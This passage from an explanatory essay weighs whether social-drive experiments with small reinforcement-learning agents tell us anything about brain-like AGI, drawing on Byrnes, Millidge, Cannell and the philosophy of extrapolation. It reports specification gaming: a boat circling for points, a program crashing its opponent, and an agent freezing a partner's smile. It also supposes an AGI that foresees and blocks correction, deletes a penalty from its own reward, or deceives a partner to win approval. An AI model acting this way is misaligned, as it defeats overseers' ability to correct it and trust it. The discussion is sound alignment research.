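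In a reply to the review, Cannell agreed that the tests need enough other agents, and that these must be good enough and perhaps diverse enough. He argued that large populations would take almost no extra computing power. His essay estimates that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks, could run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time or faster if the agents share most of their skills and memories. Minor characters and scenery need little computing power, and computer games already generate enormous worlds. The reviewer remained sceptical about the populations. The review had already pointed out a conflict between having agents share most of their minds and testing many different sets of instincts. The genetic nudges behind human altruism may have taken half a billion years to evolve, and Bayesian Investor doubts that developers can run enough simulations to find substitutes.

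A commenter under the review thought the cost of computing was a smaller problem than populating the simulation with humanlike minds. The commenter argued that the test is useful only if the AGI lives among such minds, and that nobody knows how to make them without uploading real people. Cannell would fill his worlds mainly with other AGIs and simpler characters. The tests would therefore measure how well AGIs treat one another, and a developer would have to assume that they will treat humans the same way.

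### Millidge's argument from shared architecture

In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge examines how the brain produces values by comparing its parts with machine-learning systems, so his case does not depend on sealed simulations. In his account, the sensory and language areas of the cortex learn by predicting their input, as large neural networks do, and together they form a world model. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, run model-free RL, probably of the actor-critic kind. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns through RL how to direct the world model over long chains of thought. Millidge compares it to a controller that learns how to prompt a language model. Planning is one of the skills it learns, and it stays slow and effortful because nothing in the brain is specialised for long step-by-step calculation.

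In the discussion below the post, Millidge predicted that near-term AGI would have almost the same design, combining model-free and model-based RL around a world model trained by prediction. He expected a language model at its centre, perhaps with vision and other senses, and RL training on a very wide range of tasks. If so, researchers can already study working versions of the main parts, and what they learn should apply to the finished system. Millidge calls this account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, and he limits it to near-term systems, excluding any that later improve themselves far beyond human level.

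Byrnes disputed the description of the brain, but mostly over the meaning of "model-based RL", as *All of beren's Comments + Replies* shows ("beren" is Millidge's username). Byrnes applies the term to the whole brain. Millidge keeps it for systems that choose actions by simulating their consequences, usually one step at a time, and says the basal ganglia do not do this. They agree that such simulation is not built into the brain, though a person can learn to do it.

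They differ more on what AGI will look like. Byrnes took Millidge to expect that language models would become AGI with more layers and more training on human feedback. Byrnes doubts that they will, and assumes that researchers will then turn to designs built around RL, which keep learning while in use. He wrote that if he shared Millidge's view, he would probably stop studying the hypothalamus. Millidge doubted that they were imagining different designs, because he also expects RL to play a large part. But he thought that almost any future AGI would include a language model, whose concepts the reward system could use.

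Among current systems, Millidge's argument favours large models trained on human language as a guide to brain-like AGI, which is awkward for research on innate drives. He believes that human values are mainly concepts learned through language and culture, only loosely tied to innate drives. He would also prefer to leave out drives for status, power and survival, which he considers the source of much that is dangerous in people. A small agent like those of Yoshida and Man has a model-free learner, roughly equivalent to the basal ganglia, but nothing like the cortex, where Millidge thinks most human values are held.

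Another participant in the discussion, Charlie Steiner, suggested that the brain's learning also depends on what evolution makes people pay attention to. Babies, for example, stare at faces long before doing so is useful to them. Millidge answered that such biases mainly speed up learning when data are scarce, and that a system learning purely by prediction would form the same concepts anyway. If he is wrong, a network without these biases might form different concepts of other people, and a social drive attached to those concepts could have different effects.

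A commenter other than Byrnes made the most direct objection, arguing that similar structure is little evidence of similar behaviour. Version 1 of the chess program Stockfish and a much later version have similar structures, and so do the brains of a supervillain and an average person. The commenter added that AI systems may resemble brains only because certain structures are useful for any kind of work, whatever the system's values.

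The supervillain example shows that a brain-like design does not guarantee good values, but neither Cannell nor Millidge claims that it does, and a simulation study at least keeps both the design and the drive the same. The Stockfish example is harder to answer, because both versions have the same goal, to win at chess, and still choose different moves. Similarly, a weak agent and a strong one could have the same social drive and satisfy it by different means. Millidge limits his argument to near-term systems, which reduces the gap in strength it has to cover, but a small simulated agent would still be far weaker than a human-level AGI.

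### Premises about learning rules, planning and scale

Applying the results of current simulations to brain-like AGI requires assuming that a drive has much the same effect under different learning rules. Cannell supports this by observing that networks with similar goals and data develop equivalent internal features, whether they are biological or electronic. He also expects future replacements for backpropagation, the usual basis for learning in deep networks, to look more like the brain's methods. His evidence is mainly about how networks represent images and language, but it would have to hold for motives too.

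The case also depends on whether an agent that can compare many possible plans would satisfy its drive in broadly the same way as one that relies on habit. The small agents in the studies by Yoshida and Man, Hughes's team and Jaques's team use model-free algorithms, while Cannell and Millidge both expect AGI to think ahead with a rich world model. Cannell's design connects the altruistic drive directly to the planning system, so an experiment without a planner leaves out the connection he considers hardest to make.

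For the results to carry over to larger agents, altruism would have to change with size and training in a way that small trials can reveal, including any switch from selfishness to altruism. Researchers who have only small agents depend completely on this premise, while Cannell could rely on it less because he plans to test full-scale agents before release.

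## The case that the results will not carry over

Byrnes provides most of the argument against transfer, but he directs it at plans for AGI, so applying it to experiments like those of Yoshida and Man takes some inference. He expects brain-like AGI to use an algorithm that nobody has published, and he thinks human social drives reward particular thoughts, which today's small agents cannot have. However, he also treats the bad behaviour of current RL agents as good evidence about AGI, which complicates the argument.

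### An unpublished algorithm in new circumstances

*Reward Function Design*, which Byrnes posted in December 2025, describes brain-like AGI as a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic model-based RL. He places it in the same broad family as MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans its moves in games using a learned model. He guesses that researchers have published about 500 algorithms in this family, all different from one another and from the brain's.

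Byrnes defines the family broadly, to include any algorithm that learns from reward and plans with a world model that it keeps correcting. Most agents in the social-drive experiments have no world model to plan with, so they fall outside even this broad family. That is a reason to doubt that their results will carry over, but a weak one by itself. A difference between two learning algorithms matters only if it changes the behavior that a drive produces, and the claim that the brain's algorithm is unpublished doesn't identify such a difference.

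Byrnes also expects circumstances to affect behaviour. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he considers giving an AGI drives modelled on human ones, and warns that "we can't blithely assume that the same drives will yield the same behaviors". Human drives have always operated in people who grew up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and an AGI would grow up differently.

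This warning concerns using humans to predict an AGI that learns as they do. A simulated agent would seem to be a worse guide than a person, because it differs from the AGI in its algorithm as well as its circumstances, but an experimenter can change the agent's circumstances and see whether its behaviour changes. Yoshida and Man did this on a small scale when they tested their drive in three worlds, and coupled agents helped their partners in all of them.

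According to Byrnes, developers could predict an AGI's behaviour from human behaviour if the AGI resembled humans in every respect, but he is sure that it won't. He concludes that developers will have to understand how innate drives combine with experience to produce moral feelings, and says that no textbook yet explains this. He hopes that tests in sealed environments will provide extra evidence, but doubts that they would be enough without that understanding.

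Continual learning is another reason the results may not carry over. Developers can choose an AGI's childhood, much as parents do, but afterwards it will keep learning from the real world and settle into whatever suits its drives there. A simulated agent whose connections are frozen after training shows only what its drives produced during training. Byrnes thinks an AGI's childhood still matters somewhat, partly because it might make permanent changes to itself early on.

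### Reward for a thought

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outward actions and the state of the world. He says in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that almost every reward function in research on RL and language models fits this description. Curiosity rewards are an exception, because they depend on what the learner finds new. He believes human social drives are another.

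His main example is Sympathy Reward, which is pleasure when a friend seems to feel good and displeasure when a friend seems to feel bad. *Social drives 1* (2025) describes its effects on everyday life, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a circuit for it. Suppose Ana watches her friend Ben enjoy a meal. In simplified form, the circuit works like this:

1. Over her lifetime, Ana's cortex has learned patterns of activity that represent her own feelings. A predictor has learned which of these patterns goes with actual pleasure. It trained only on Ana's own pleasure.
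2. Crude innate detectors in her brainstem respond to Ben's face and voice and switch on a signal that means "I am thinking of a person". Another learned predictor can switch on the same signal when Ana merely thinks about Ben.
3. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws her attention away from her own body. The patterns for feelings then settle on whatever fits the rest of her thought, which is about Ben. He seems to be enjoying himself, so the pattern for pleasure becomes active.
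4. The predictor responds to this pattern as it would to her own pleasure. Her Steering Subsystem receives "pleasure" while the person signal is on, and treats the combination as someone else's pleasure.
5. The circuit issues a reward. The reward is positive if Ana's brain currently classes Ben as a friend and negative if it classes him as an enemy. Its size depends on how important the encounter feels to her.

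Byrnes presents this in diagrams, but a rough formula for the last step would be

reward = importance × friendship × apparent pleasure

where friendship is negative for an enemy and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person seems to suffer. With importance at 2, friendship at 1 and apparent pleasure at −3, Ana's reward is −6. If friendship were −1, Ben's suffering would earn her 6, which is spite. Byrnes is inclined to keep friendship positive in an AGI at all times, though he suspects this could have side effects.

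The mechanism goes through Ana's own feelings to solve the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another part of Byrnes's introductory series, gives the example of a punch in the stomach. A predictor trained on the thought of being punched oneself also responds weakly to the thought of someone else being punched, because the two thoughts overlap. The predictor has a fixed connection to the innate circuits, so they can react to its output without any other information about the thought.

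The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the other person is thinking about the learner. Ben's face affects Ana most strongly when he makes eye contact with her, and he is usually thinking about her then. The circuit therefore often rewards her when he is pleased with her, and she comes to want him to like her. She can also get a faint version of the reward by imagining how she would look to people she admires, which Byrnes thinks is where pride comes from.

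Because these drives respond to thoughts, they still work when nobody else is present. Byrnes uses spiders as an example. An innate circuit can detect a spider in view, but not one that a person only knows is nearby. If only the sight of spiders triggered punishment, the learner would find that closing its eyes stops the punishment, and it would soon stop worrying about spiders it couldn't see. In the brain, he argues, learned predictors feed into the reward itself, so the thought of a hidden spider keeps producing real punishment. Similarly, Ana feels bad when she believes that Ben is suffering in another country. Her brain updates its person detector only when a person is present, so she doesn't gradually learn to disregard absent friends.

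### What small agents use instead

According to Byrnes's 2026 notes, an AGI could run these drives only if it had concepts of human emotions that code outside its learned model could identify. It would also have to use those concepts when thinking about people, and the resulting thoughts would have to trigger the reward.

Yoshida and Man's Possessor, with its tiny network and very simple world, has no concept of another creature's happiness for an innate circuit to detect. In the 2024 study, its reward used the Partner's true energy instead. This was a sensible choice for such a small agent, but it makes a different drive specification from the one Byrnes describes. The two can even reward different behaviour:

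| Event | Reward from the partner's true energy | Sympathy Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The partner becomes hungry out of sight | Penalty | Penalty only if the agent thinks of it |
| The agent turns its attention away from a hungry partner | No effect | Relief |
| The agent wrongly believes that the partner has eaten | No effect | Reward |
| The agent imagines a well-fed partner | No effect | Some reward |

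Turning away from suffering is a serious problem in people. Byrnes says that Sympathy Reward motivates them to relieve suffering, but also to avoid noticing it, to see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than a person, or to convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. He finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He partly explains this by saying that people enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate (an effect of Approval Reward) and that anxiety holds their attention, and love may play a part too.

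Yoshida and Man's agent earns the Partner's share of the reward only when the Partner's energy rises, so it learns to pass food and gains nothing by looking away. An agent with Sympathy Reward might learn to look away from the Partner instead of helping. The experiment may therefore overstate how much help the human drive would produce by itself.

It also leaves out a conflict that Byrnes considers central. He expects a powerful AGI with Sympathy Reward alone to maximise pleasure regardless of what people want, for example by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to counteract this through pride and respect for other people's preferences, but worries that it might not hold up if the AGI had far more power than people. He finds the combined effects of the two drives harder to predict than those of either one alone. The conflict cannot arise when a partner's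 whole welfare is one energy level, because the partner has no preferences that a well-meaning agent could override.

Two of the experiments come closer to non-behaviorist reward because the social part of the reward depends on something the agent has learned. In Yoshida and Man's 2025 study this is the decoder, and in one version of Jaques's study it is the model of other agents. In both, though, the experimenters decided in advance what the learned part would predict and connected its output to the reward. They did not have to find a concept inside a large, unlabelled world model, which Byrnes considers the hard part.

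These experiments suggest that the obstacle is the agents' small size, not simulation itself. A larger agent might form real concepts of other creatures' feelings, and researchers could then find the right concept in its network and connect it to the reward. Cannell proposed something similar, and Byrnes currently leans towards this method for AGI.

The mismatch also depends on a theory that may be wrong. Byrnes calls his examples of social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus the person signal and the friend-or-enemy signal might be. Some social drives could be simple enough for a small simulated agent to run exactly. For example, rats free other rats from restraints, and Byrnes allows that they might do it because an innate circuit rewards the sound of a happy squeak.

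### The record of specification gaming

Byrnes relies on current RL when he argues that AGI could be dangerous. He claims that any AGI that chooses its actions through RL, or by searching through possible plans, will tend to be ruthless unless somebody finds a much better reward function, though he mostly exempts large language models. He supports this claim with theory and with the experience of people who have worked with these algorithms, especially in the 2010s. Much of that experience involves specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend.

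Lehman and colleagues (2018) described a student who used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best performers, to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The winning program requested moves extremely far away. Its opponent ran out of memory representing the enormous board and crashed, which counted as a loss.

The other case, which Byrnes mentions in *Reward Function Design*, comes from the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that an agent trained on the score would learn to race. Instead, the agent learned to circle, hitting the same few targets as they reappeared, and never finished the course.

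According to Byrnes, these algorithms are built to produce such results. A programmer writes the reward function as code, and training improves the agent's score on that code. No step of the process refers to what the programmer meant. In a game this does little harm, because the programmer notices the trick and closes the loophole. An AGI that could plan in the real world might foresee the correction and prevent it.

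Byrnes applies this to an AI that earns reward when its supervisor smiles. He expects it to want smiles rather than become kind, because a smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward and matches it more exactly. Freezing the partner's face in the toy world described earlier is the same failure. Some researchers dispute that RL agents seek reward at all, but Byrnes's conclusion requires only that nothing in their training makes them care about people.

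Goal misgeneralization can also make a good reward function fail. A planning agent judges a new plan with its value function, before the reward function responds to the outcome. If a designer includes a penalty for hurting the partner, but the partner never gets hurt in training, the penalty has no effect on what the agent wants. Byrnes points out that a sufficiently clever agent might delete the penalty from its own reward function before it ever applied. He thinks the clearest examples of misgeneralization come from people, who may refuse an addictive drug because they expect to find it rewarding and don't want to become addicts.

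Some people hope that early AGIs will misbehave visibly and that developers will then find a fix. Byrnes answers that researchers have had ruthless RL agents to study for decades and still have no solution. This is a fair warning that seeing a failure is different from knowing how to fix it. It is a weaker argument against experiments with social drives, because for most of those decades researchers wanted high scores, and closing any loophole an agent exploited gave them what they wanted. Few tried to make an agent care about anyone. Byrnes himself is urging researchers to create a field of reward function design, which suggests that the lack of a solution partly reflects a lack of effort.

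He also doubts that automated trial and error would find a suitable drive. He roughly estimates that evolution used as much computation to find the human drives as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. With far less computation, developers could search only over a few adjustable numbers in a reward function they had already written. If they did that with today's reward functions, he expects every resulting AI would be ruthless. If he is right, simulation would be useful mainly for testing drives that somebody had already worked out by other means.

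### Why bad results might transfer when good ones do not

One objection to this argument is that if an agent driving a boat in circles is evidence about AGI, then an agent that feeds its hungry partner should be evidence too. Both are small networks in toy worlds, and neither has a brain-like learning algorithm.

A defender of Byrnes can reply that the two results support different kinds of claim. Specification gaming occurs in many tasks and under very different algorithms. The tic-tac-toe program came from simulated evolution and the boat from deep RL, yet both exploited a gap between the score and the designer's intention, so the failure has already carried over from one kind of learner to another. We also have reason to expect more of it from stronger learners, since they can find more ways to raise the score.

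A good result usually shows only that a particular agent, in a particular world, did not find a harmful way to earn its reward. Some good results don't hold even when one standard algorithm is replaced with another. In Pihlakas's sharing task, for instance, a fixed layout helped the best PPO agents but none of the A2C agents.

A trial in the toy world with the smiling partner can look safe simply because the agent never finds the hidden sequence. Suppose the agent has six possible actions and explores at random. The chance that any given 12 steps in a row match the sequence is 1 in 6¹², or about 1 in 2.2 billion. Over a million steps of training, the agent has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever performing it. The trial would almost certainly look safe whether or not the sequence existed, so a safe-looking trial is almost no evidence that the sequence doesn't exist. If one agent did find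 it, that would prove the reward function had a flaw, which any later agent could also exploit.

This reply justifies some asymmetry, but less than Byrnes's argument needs. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a long list of specification gaming failures, but nobody keeps a matching list of agents that did what their designers wanted. Byrnes accepts that the literature contains many such agents. Krakovna's list shows that the failure is common and occurs in many settings, but not what fraction of agents fail this way.

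The reply also compares a general lesson from the bad results with the particular details of the good ones. The lesson is that a strong optimiser will exploit a badly written score, and it carries over to AGI even if particular exploits, such as crashing an opponent's memory, do not. Good results can support general principles too. Yoshida and Man found that agents did not help a hungry partner just because they observed its hunger, but did when they were rewarded for relieving it. This agrees with Byrnes's own view that a learner eventually drops any desire that fails to predict reward, and it is no more specific to food-sharing than the boat result is to racing.

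According to Byrnes, humans choose their actions through RL and planning but are not ruthless all the time because their reward is non-behaviorist. If he is right, the tendency to ruthlessness comes from combining RL with the usual kinds of reward function. Nearly all current agents have had such rewards, so their bad results are little direct evidence about an AGI with Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

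Such an AGI is still a concern because its social drives would depend on learned predictors, and optimising against a learned model often produces nonsense. For example, when researchers search for the image that a classifier scores most highly, they get bizarre patterns unless they add further constraints. An AGI might similarly find thoughts or situations that trigger its sympathy circuit without making anyone happy. Byrnes agrees that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some non-behaviorist rewards.

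He describes a related dilemma in his 2026 notes. If the predictors keep learning, the AGI may eventually reach situations, perhaps through new technology, where the signals that train them no longer match what the designers intended. If the predictors stop learning, what they learned may lose its meaning as the AGI's understanding of the world changes. He leans towards letting them keep learning, as they do in people, but he has no solution.

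The asymmetry is strongest for failures that take skill. The boat and the tic-tac-toe program scored very well on their designers' measures, and a more capable learner could be expected to score at least as well. Many bad results in simulation, however, come from a lack of skill. The agents that failed Pihlakas's homeostatic tasks, for example, had not learned them, and a stronger learner with the same reward function might succeed.

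## The case that only some kinds of result carry over

A simulation can support several claims, and some may apply to brain-like AGI even if others don't. "This drive can make an agent help its partner" is a much weaker claim than "agents with this drive help in 95 per cent of cases", and it could be true of an AGI that helped far less often. On this middle view, it makes no sense to accept or reject simulations as a whole. This view draws mostly on ideas from biology and economics, where researchers have long had to decide whether a finding in rats applies to people, or whether a policy that worked in one place will work in another.

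### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What the two learners must share |
|---|---|---|
| A drive can produce helping in some learner | An agent that shares its partner's hunger passes it food | A route from the drive to helping that nothing blocks or outweighs |
| A specification has an exploitable flaw | An agent that earns points for smiles can earn more by freezing its partner's face | The reward function and a world that allows the exploit |
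| Specification A does better than B | Agents that share a partner's hunger help more than agents that only observe it | Whatever puts the two drives in that order |
| Agents help in 95 per cent of cases | Of 100 trained agents, 95 keep their partner fed | Almost everything, including the situations they meet |

One successful agent is enough to prove that a drive can produce helping in some learner. Extending the claim to AGI requires more evidence, because something in the AGI might prevent the drive from producing helping.

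A flaw in a specification depends on the reward function and the world, and exists whether or not any agent finds it. In the toy world with the smiling partner, freezing the face earns more reward than bringing food. A researcher who knew the hidden sequence could confirm this by playing it by hand. The same reward function would have the same flaw for an AGI that could freeze faces in its own world. But the AGI might never discover the trick, or might not use it because it had learned to value something other than reward. Some exploits also depend on a fault in the simulator, like the tic-tac-toe program's trick of crashing its opponent.

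Comparisons between drives are less reliable. Hughes's team found that envy worked better in Harvest and guilt worked better in Cleanup. If changing the game can change which drive works better, changing the learner might too. A comparison is more reliable when there is an argument that it holds for any competent learner. Yoshida and Man gave such an argument for their simplest world. They found that observing a partner's hunger is not enough to make an agent help there, and this result doesn't depend on the algorithm they used.

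It is hardest to carry over a rate, such as the share of agents that help. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes three levels at which two populations can differ. Their circumstances can differ, one thing can affect another more strongly in one population, or the effect can be missing from one of them altogether. Khosrowi writes about economic policy, but a simplified version of the paper's formula also works for a drive:

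effect of the drive = b + g × W

Here the effect is the number of extra meals the partner gets per episode because of the drive. W is how accurately the agent reads the partner's feelings, from 0 to 1, g is how much the effect changes as W goes from 0 to 1, and b is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on W. Suppose that for small agents b is 1, g is 4 and W is 0.5, so the drive adds 3 meals. If an AGI differs only in having a W of 0.9, a researcher can correct for this and predict 4.6. But an agent that reads feelings well might also find a hungry partner more unpleasant to be near, and stay away. If this changed g to −2, the partner would get 0.8 fewer meals because of the drive, and the corrected prediction of 4.6 would be further off than the original 3.

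Khosrowi gives the example of extra teaching, which might help pupils in one population but lower results in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. Adjusting for the amount of extra teaching is useful only if the teaching affects results in the same direction in both populations.

### The extrapolator's circle

A researcher seems to need detailed knowledge of two learners to find out whether they share the features a claim depends on. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Researchers use a model, such as a rat, because they cannot study the target directly. But to know that the model is a good one, they apparently must already know how the target works, in which case they no longer need the model.

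Assuming that results carry over until somebody finds a relevant difference would not solve the problem. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, the less researchers know about the model and the target, the fewer differences they will have found, so ignorance would make the inference look stronger. This flaw is especially serious for brain-like AGI, since nobody can inspect one to look for differences.

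Steel's remedy is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out, step by step, how the cause produces its effect in the model, then compare the model with the target only at the steps where important differences are likely.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, which causes cancer in rats but did not appear to do so in mice. Nobody could ethically test it on people, so researchers compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison much more effectively than rats or humans did. In rat liver cells, a product of the poison attached to DNA, and the cells developed a particular mutation unusually often. Human cells in the laboratory developed the same mutation. The researchers concluded that rats were the better model for people, although they had not traced the whole process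 in a living person.

The best step to compare is a late one that every effect must pass through. Khosrowi explains that if the cause still makes a difference at that step, nothing earlier in the target has blocked it.

Another review, *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009), sets out the formal result behind the method. If every route from the cause to the effect in the model pushes in the same direction, and at least some members of the target population have the mechanism in working order, then the cause promotes the effect in the target too. The result doesn't give the size of the effect, so it supports claims that a drive can produce helping, but not claims about how often it does. Comparing mechanisms can sometimes set a rough limit on the size. Trott points out that human cells had more of the poison attached to their DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the danger to rats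 is a lower bound on the danger to people. However, the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, which might account for some of the difference.

### Comparing the steps of a social drive

A drive to relieve a partner's hunger might work like this:

1. The partner becomes hungry.
2. The agent notices the partner and estimates how it feels.
3. The estimate triggers a penalty, and relief brings a reward.
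4. These signals change what the agent values.
5. The agent chooses among the actions it can think of.
6. The partner gets food.

A small agent and a brain-like AGI probably differ at step 2. Yoshida and Man's first agents did not have to estimate anything, and they had only one partner and some food to attend to. An AGI would have many other things competing for its attention. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes suggests that developers should probably make it rewarding for an AGI just to pay attention to people. A simulation without distractions could not show whether this reward is necessary.

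Helping always depends on the choice at step 5, so that is the natural place to compare learners. In a simulation, a researcher could offer the agent several ways to end its discomfort, such as feeding the partner, walking away or freezing its face in a smile, and see which it prefers. Differences between two learners at earlier steps would then matter only if they changed that preference.

Human-like sympathy seems to violate a condition of Steel's formal result, because sympathy can lead people to look away as well as to help. Yoshida and Man's experiment shows only that sharing a partner's hunger can lead to helping when the agent cannot escape the feeling. If an AGI can escape it, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Researchers could partly fix this by building small agents that can look away.

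A larger obstacle is that nobody can examine an AGI at step 5 before building one. The aflatoxin researchers had human cells and records showing that exposed people developed liver cancer at higher rates. They wanted to know whether aflatoxin had caused the cancers, rather than hepatitis B, which was also common in those populations. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an existing effect in this way from predicting what will happen when a cause is introduced for the first time, and argues that Steel's method is much weaker for prediction. For example, if nobody in a region has ever owned a mosquito net, researchers cannot tell from local data whether people will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Predicting the behaviour of an unbuilt AGI is even harder, because the target population does not exist.

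Khosrowi's partial solution is to study pieces of the process separately. A researcher could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask local people what they would do with a free net. For brain-like AGI, the nearest evidence comes from people. Psychologists can study when people who see suffering help and when they avoid it, and simulation researchers can check whether their agents face the same choice. Neither kind of study needs a finished AGI, but an AGI's upbringing and power would differ from a person's.

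Agreement at one step can also be misleading. Momennejad (2022), in *A Rubric for Human-like Agents and NeuroAI*, describes image-recognition networks whose internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. But the same networks misidentified pictures after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. Momennejad concludes that making a system more like the brain doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour. A simulated agent could likewise closely imitate a brain circuit for sympathy and still act quite differently from a person.

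### Doubts from animal research

LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, are much less hopeful about models. They accept that animal experiments can suggest ideas about human disease, but think animals are often too different from people for the experiments to test those ideas. In their version of the circle, any evidence good enough to show that an animal works like a human in the relevant way would already include much of what the experiment was supposed to reveal.

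Defenders of animal research can answer that it has a good record, whatever the philosophical difficulties. According to one such defence, all the chemicals known to cause cancer in people also cause it in rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks reply that a test should both detect harmful chemicals (sensitivity) and pass harmless ones (specificity). They cite figures from the 1980s in which long-term feeding and inhalation studies of rats and mice had detected only 12 of 26 known human carcinogens, or 46 per cent. In another set of tests, rodents developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to people, a specificity of 5 per cent.

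Taken at face value, these figures mean that harmless chemicals fail the test twice as often as harmful ones. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the two sets of chemicals were not comparable. It also illustrates LaFollette and Shanks's point that a past success rate is a guide to new cases only if the past cases were representative. One of their examples shows how small a relevant difference can be. Two forms of the chemical benzopyrene differ only in the arrangement of their rings, yet one causes cancer at several sites in several species and the other doesn't cause it at all.

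Applied to social drives, their view implies that simulations can suggest candidates and do little else. Nobody has checked a simulation result against a brain-like AGI, so there is no known success rate. But unlike toxicologists, who can't turn a rat's liver into a human one in steps, researchers can put the same reward function into many learners and change those learners one feature at a time, for example by adding a world model, to see whether the result still holds. If it holds through all the changes they can make, that is some evidence that it will hold through the ones they can't make yet.

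Other philosophers have questioned LaFollette and Shanks's division of models into those that suggest hypotheses and those that reproduce causes. *Evaluating animal models* calls this division influential but flawed and proposes a classification based on scientific practice.

### False alarms from small agents

Simulations can confirm some claims about a drive specification, and they can also give misleading evidence against one. A single helpful agent confirms that a drive can produce helping in that kind of learner. But a small agent may behave badly only because it is small, so a simulation, like the rodent tests, can make something harmless look dangerous.

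Suppose an agent earns 1 point whenever it judges that its partner is happy, and its judgments are right with probability p. The partner is unhappy until the agent feeds it. Without food, the agent wrongly judges the partner happy with probability 1 − p. With food, it rightly does so with probability p. Feeding the partner therefore raises the expected reward by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If an agent loses 0.2 points by fetching the food, helping raises its score only when p is above 0.6. A small agent that judges its partner's feelings correctly 55 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.1 from feeding the partner and loses 0.2, so it learns to leave the partner hungry. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time gains a net 0.6 on average and learns to help. The specification is the same in both cases, so a researcher who tested only the small agent would wrongly reject it.

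In Yoshida and Man's second study, for example, pairs in the row world survived less than half as long with a random decoder as with a trained one. A team that had only the random decoder would have underestimated the drive's effect.

A researcher can often identify such a false alarm by calculating how much reward the intended behaviour would have earned. If the agent earned more than that, the specification has a flaw. If it earned less, it failed to learn, and the trial provides little evidence about the specification. Pihlakas's handwritten rules make this check possible. They scored far higher than the trained agents in the sharing task, so the agents had not discovered an exploit. Another check is to give the agent the information it failed to infer, such as the partner's true energy. If the agent then helps, the original problem was its perception.

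*Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, which announced the Hamburg group's plans, gives quick success or failure as a reason to run experiments instead of building a large theory. Quick failures are useful only with checks like these, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the instinct or the agent caused the failure.

Testing drives one at a time can also cause false alarms. Byrnes, for instance, wants a desire for approval to balance an AGI's sympathy. In his 2026 notes, he reasons that extremely strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and extremely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some range in between should be useful. A trial at one strength could easily miss that range. Small agents might show that the range exists, but its exact limits are the kind of number least likely to carry over.

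### Agents with unequal power

Two of the opposing expectations about simulations appear in the comments on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, a 2022 post by Cameron Berg, who studied cognitive science at Yale and later worked on prosocial alignment at AE Studio. Berg proposed using neuroscience to work out the algorithms behind human moral behaviour, then building a refined version into AGI. Berg thought greater intelligence should not make those algorithms unrecognisable, because intelligence has little or no correlation with prosocial behaviour among humans, and even young children and chimpanzees help others. One commenter replied that this is only weak evidence about a far more capable system, because humans vary so little in intelligence.

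Another commenter asked whether human kindness is stable only because people live among others of roughly equal power. Berg had not thought much about this. A third participant cited the saying that power corrupts and suggested that a simulation might show where kindness breaks down or help designers make it stable.

A sceptic in the thread expected research on human prosociality to yield only toy models with very simple prosocial behaviour. The sceptic thought such models would not prepare an AI for hard moral dilemmas, and that their failure would be "an utterly boring result". The sceptic argued that people want humans to supervise AI because humans can handle new situations, and that being vaguely prosocial is not enough. The sceptic also expected the approach to fail when one side became much stronger than the other, citing how people treat animals other than pets. The reply was that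 researchers could train together agents that have very different amounts of computing power, see how stable their prosocial behaviour is, and adjust the strength of their instincts to keep it stable.

An example in Steel's book, recounted by Trott, supports the worry about power. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year. Wealthy landowners had held feasts and paid bonuses partly to make sure they would have labourers in future. The second crop required a faster harvest, so the landowners began renting machines, and these customs weakened once they depended less on their poorer neighbours. Someone who had accurately described the landowners' generosity before the project could still have wrongly predicted how they would behave after it.

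If helping fell steadily in the proposed experiment as the gap in computing power between the agents grew, the trend would be a warning about larger gaps, even if the exact figures applied only to those agents. A constant level of helping would be less informative, because the gap between an AGI and a person could be far wider than any in the simulation. The experiment also requires that more computing power give an agent more control over its partner, which a very simple world may not allow.

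The choice of drive also matters. In Yoshida and Man's simplest world, power is as unequal as it can be, since one agent has all the food and the other cannot act. The stronger agent still helps, because its reward depends directly on its partner's hunger and not on getting a favour in return. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries instead about honesty and helpfulness that grow out of a desire for approval. These might depend on some chance of getting caught, which a capable enough AGI could eliminate. He also thinks that pride in being honest can last without that chance, but only if the motivation develops in the right way. To test this, researchers would need a partner that can approve or disapprove of the agent, and a stronger agent that can win its approval by deceiving it.

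## Whether the learning rule changes what a drive produces

Two learners with the same drive in the same world could behave differently if they update their connection strengths by different rules. Neuroscientists have tested for decades whether the brain's rule resembles the textbook reinforcement-learning rule, and machine-learning researchers often change the algorithm but keep the reward the same. Little of this work is about social drives, but it shows how much a learner's behavior depends on its learning rule.

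### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Most of the agents in the social-drive experiments use some form of temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each step, the agent calculates a TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

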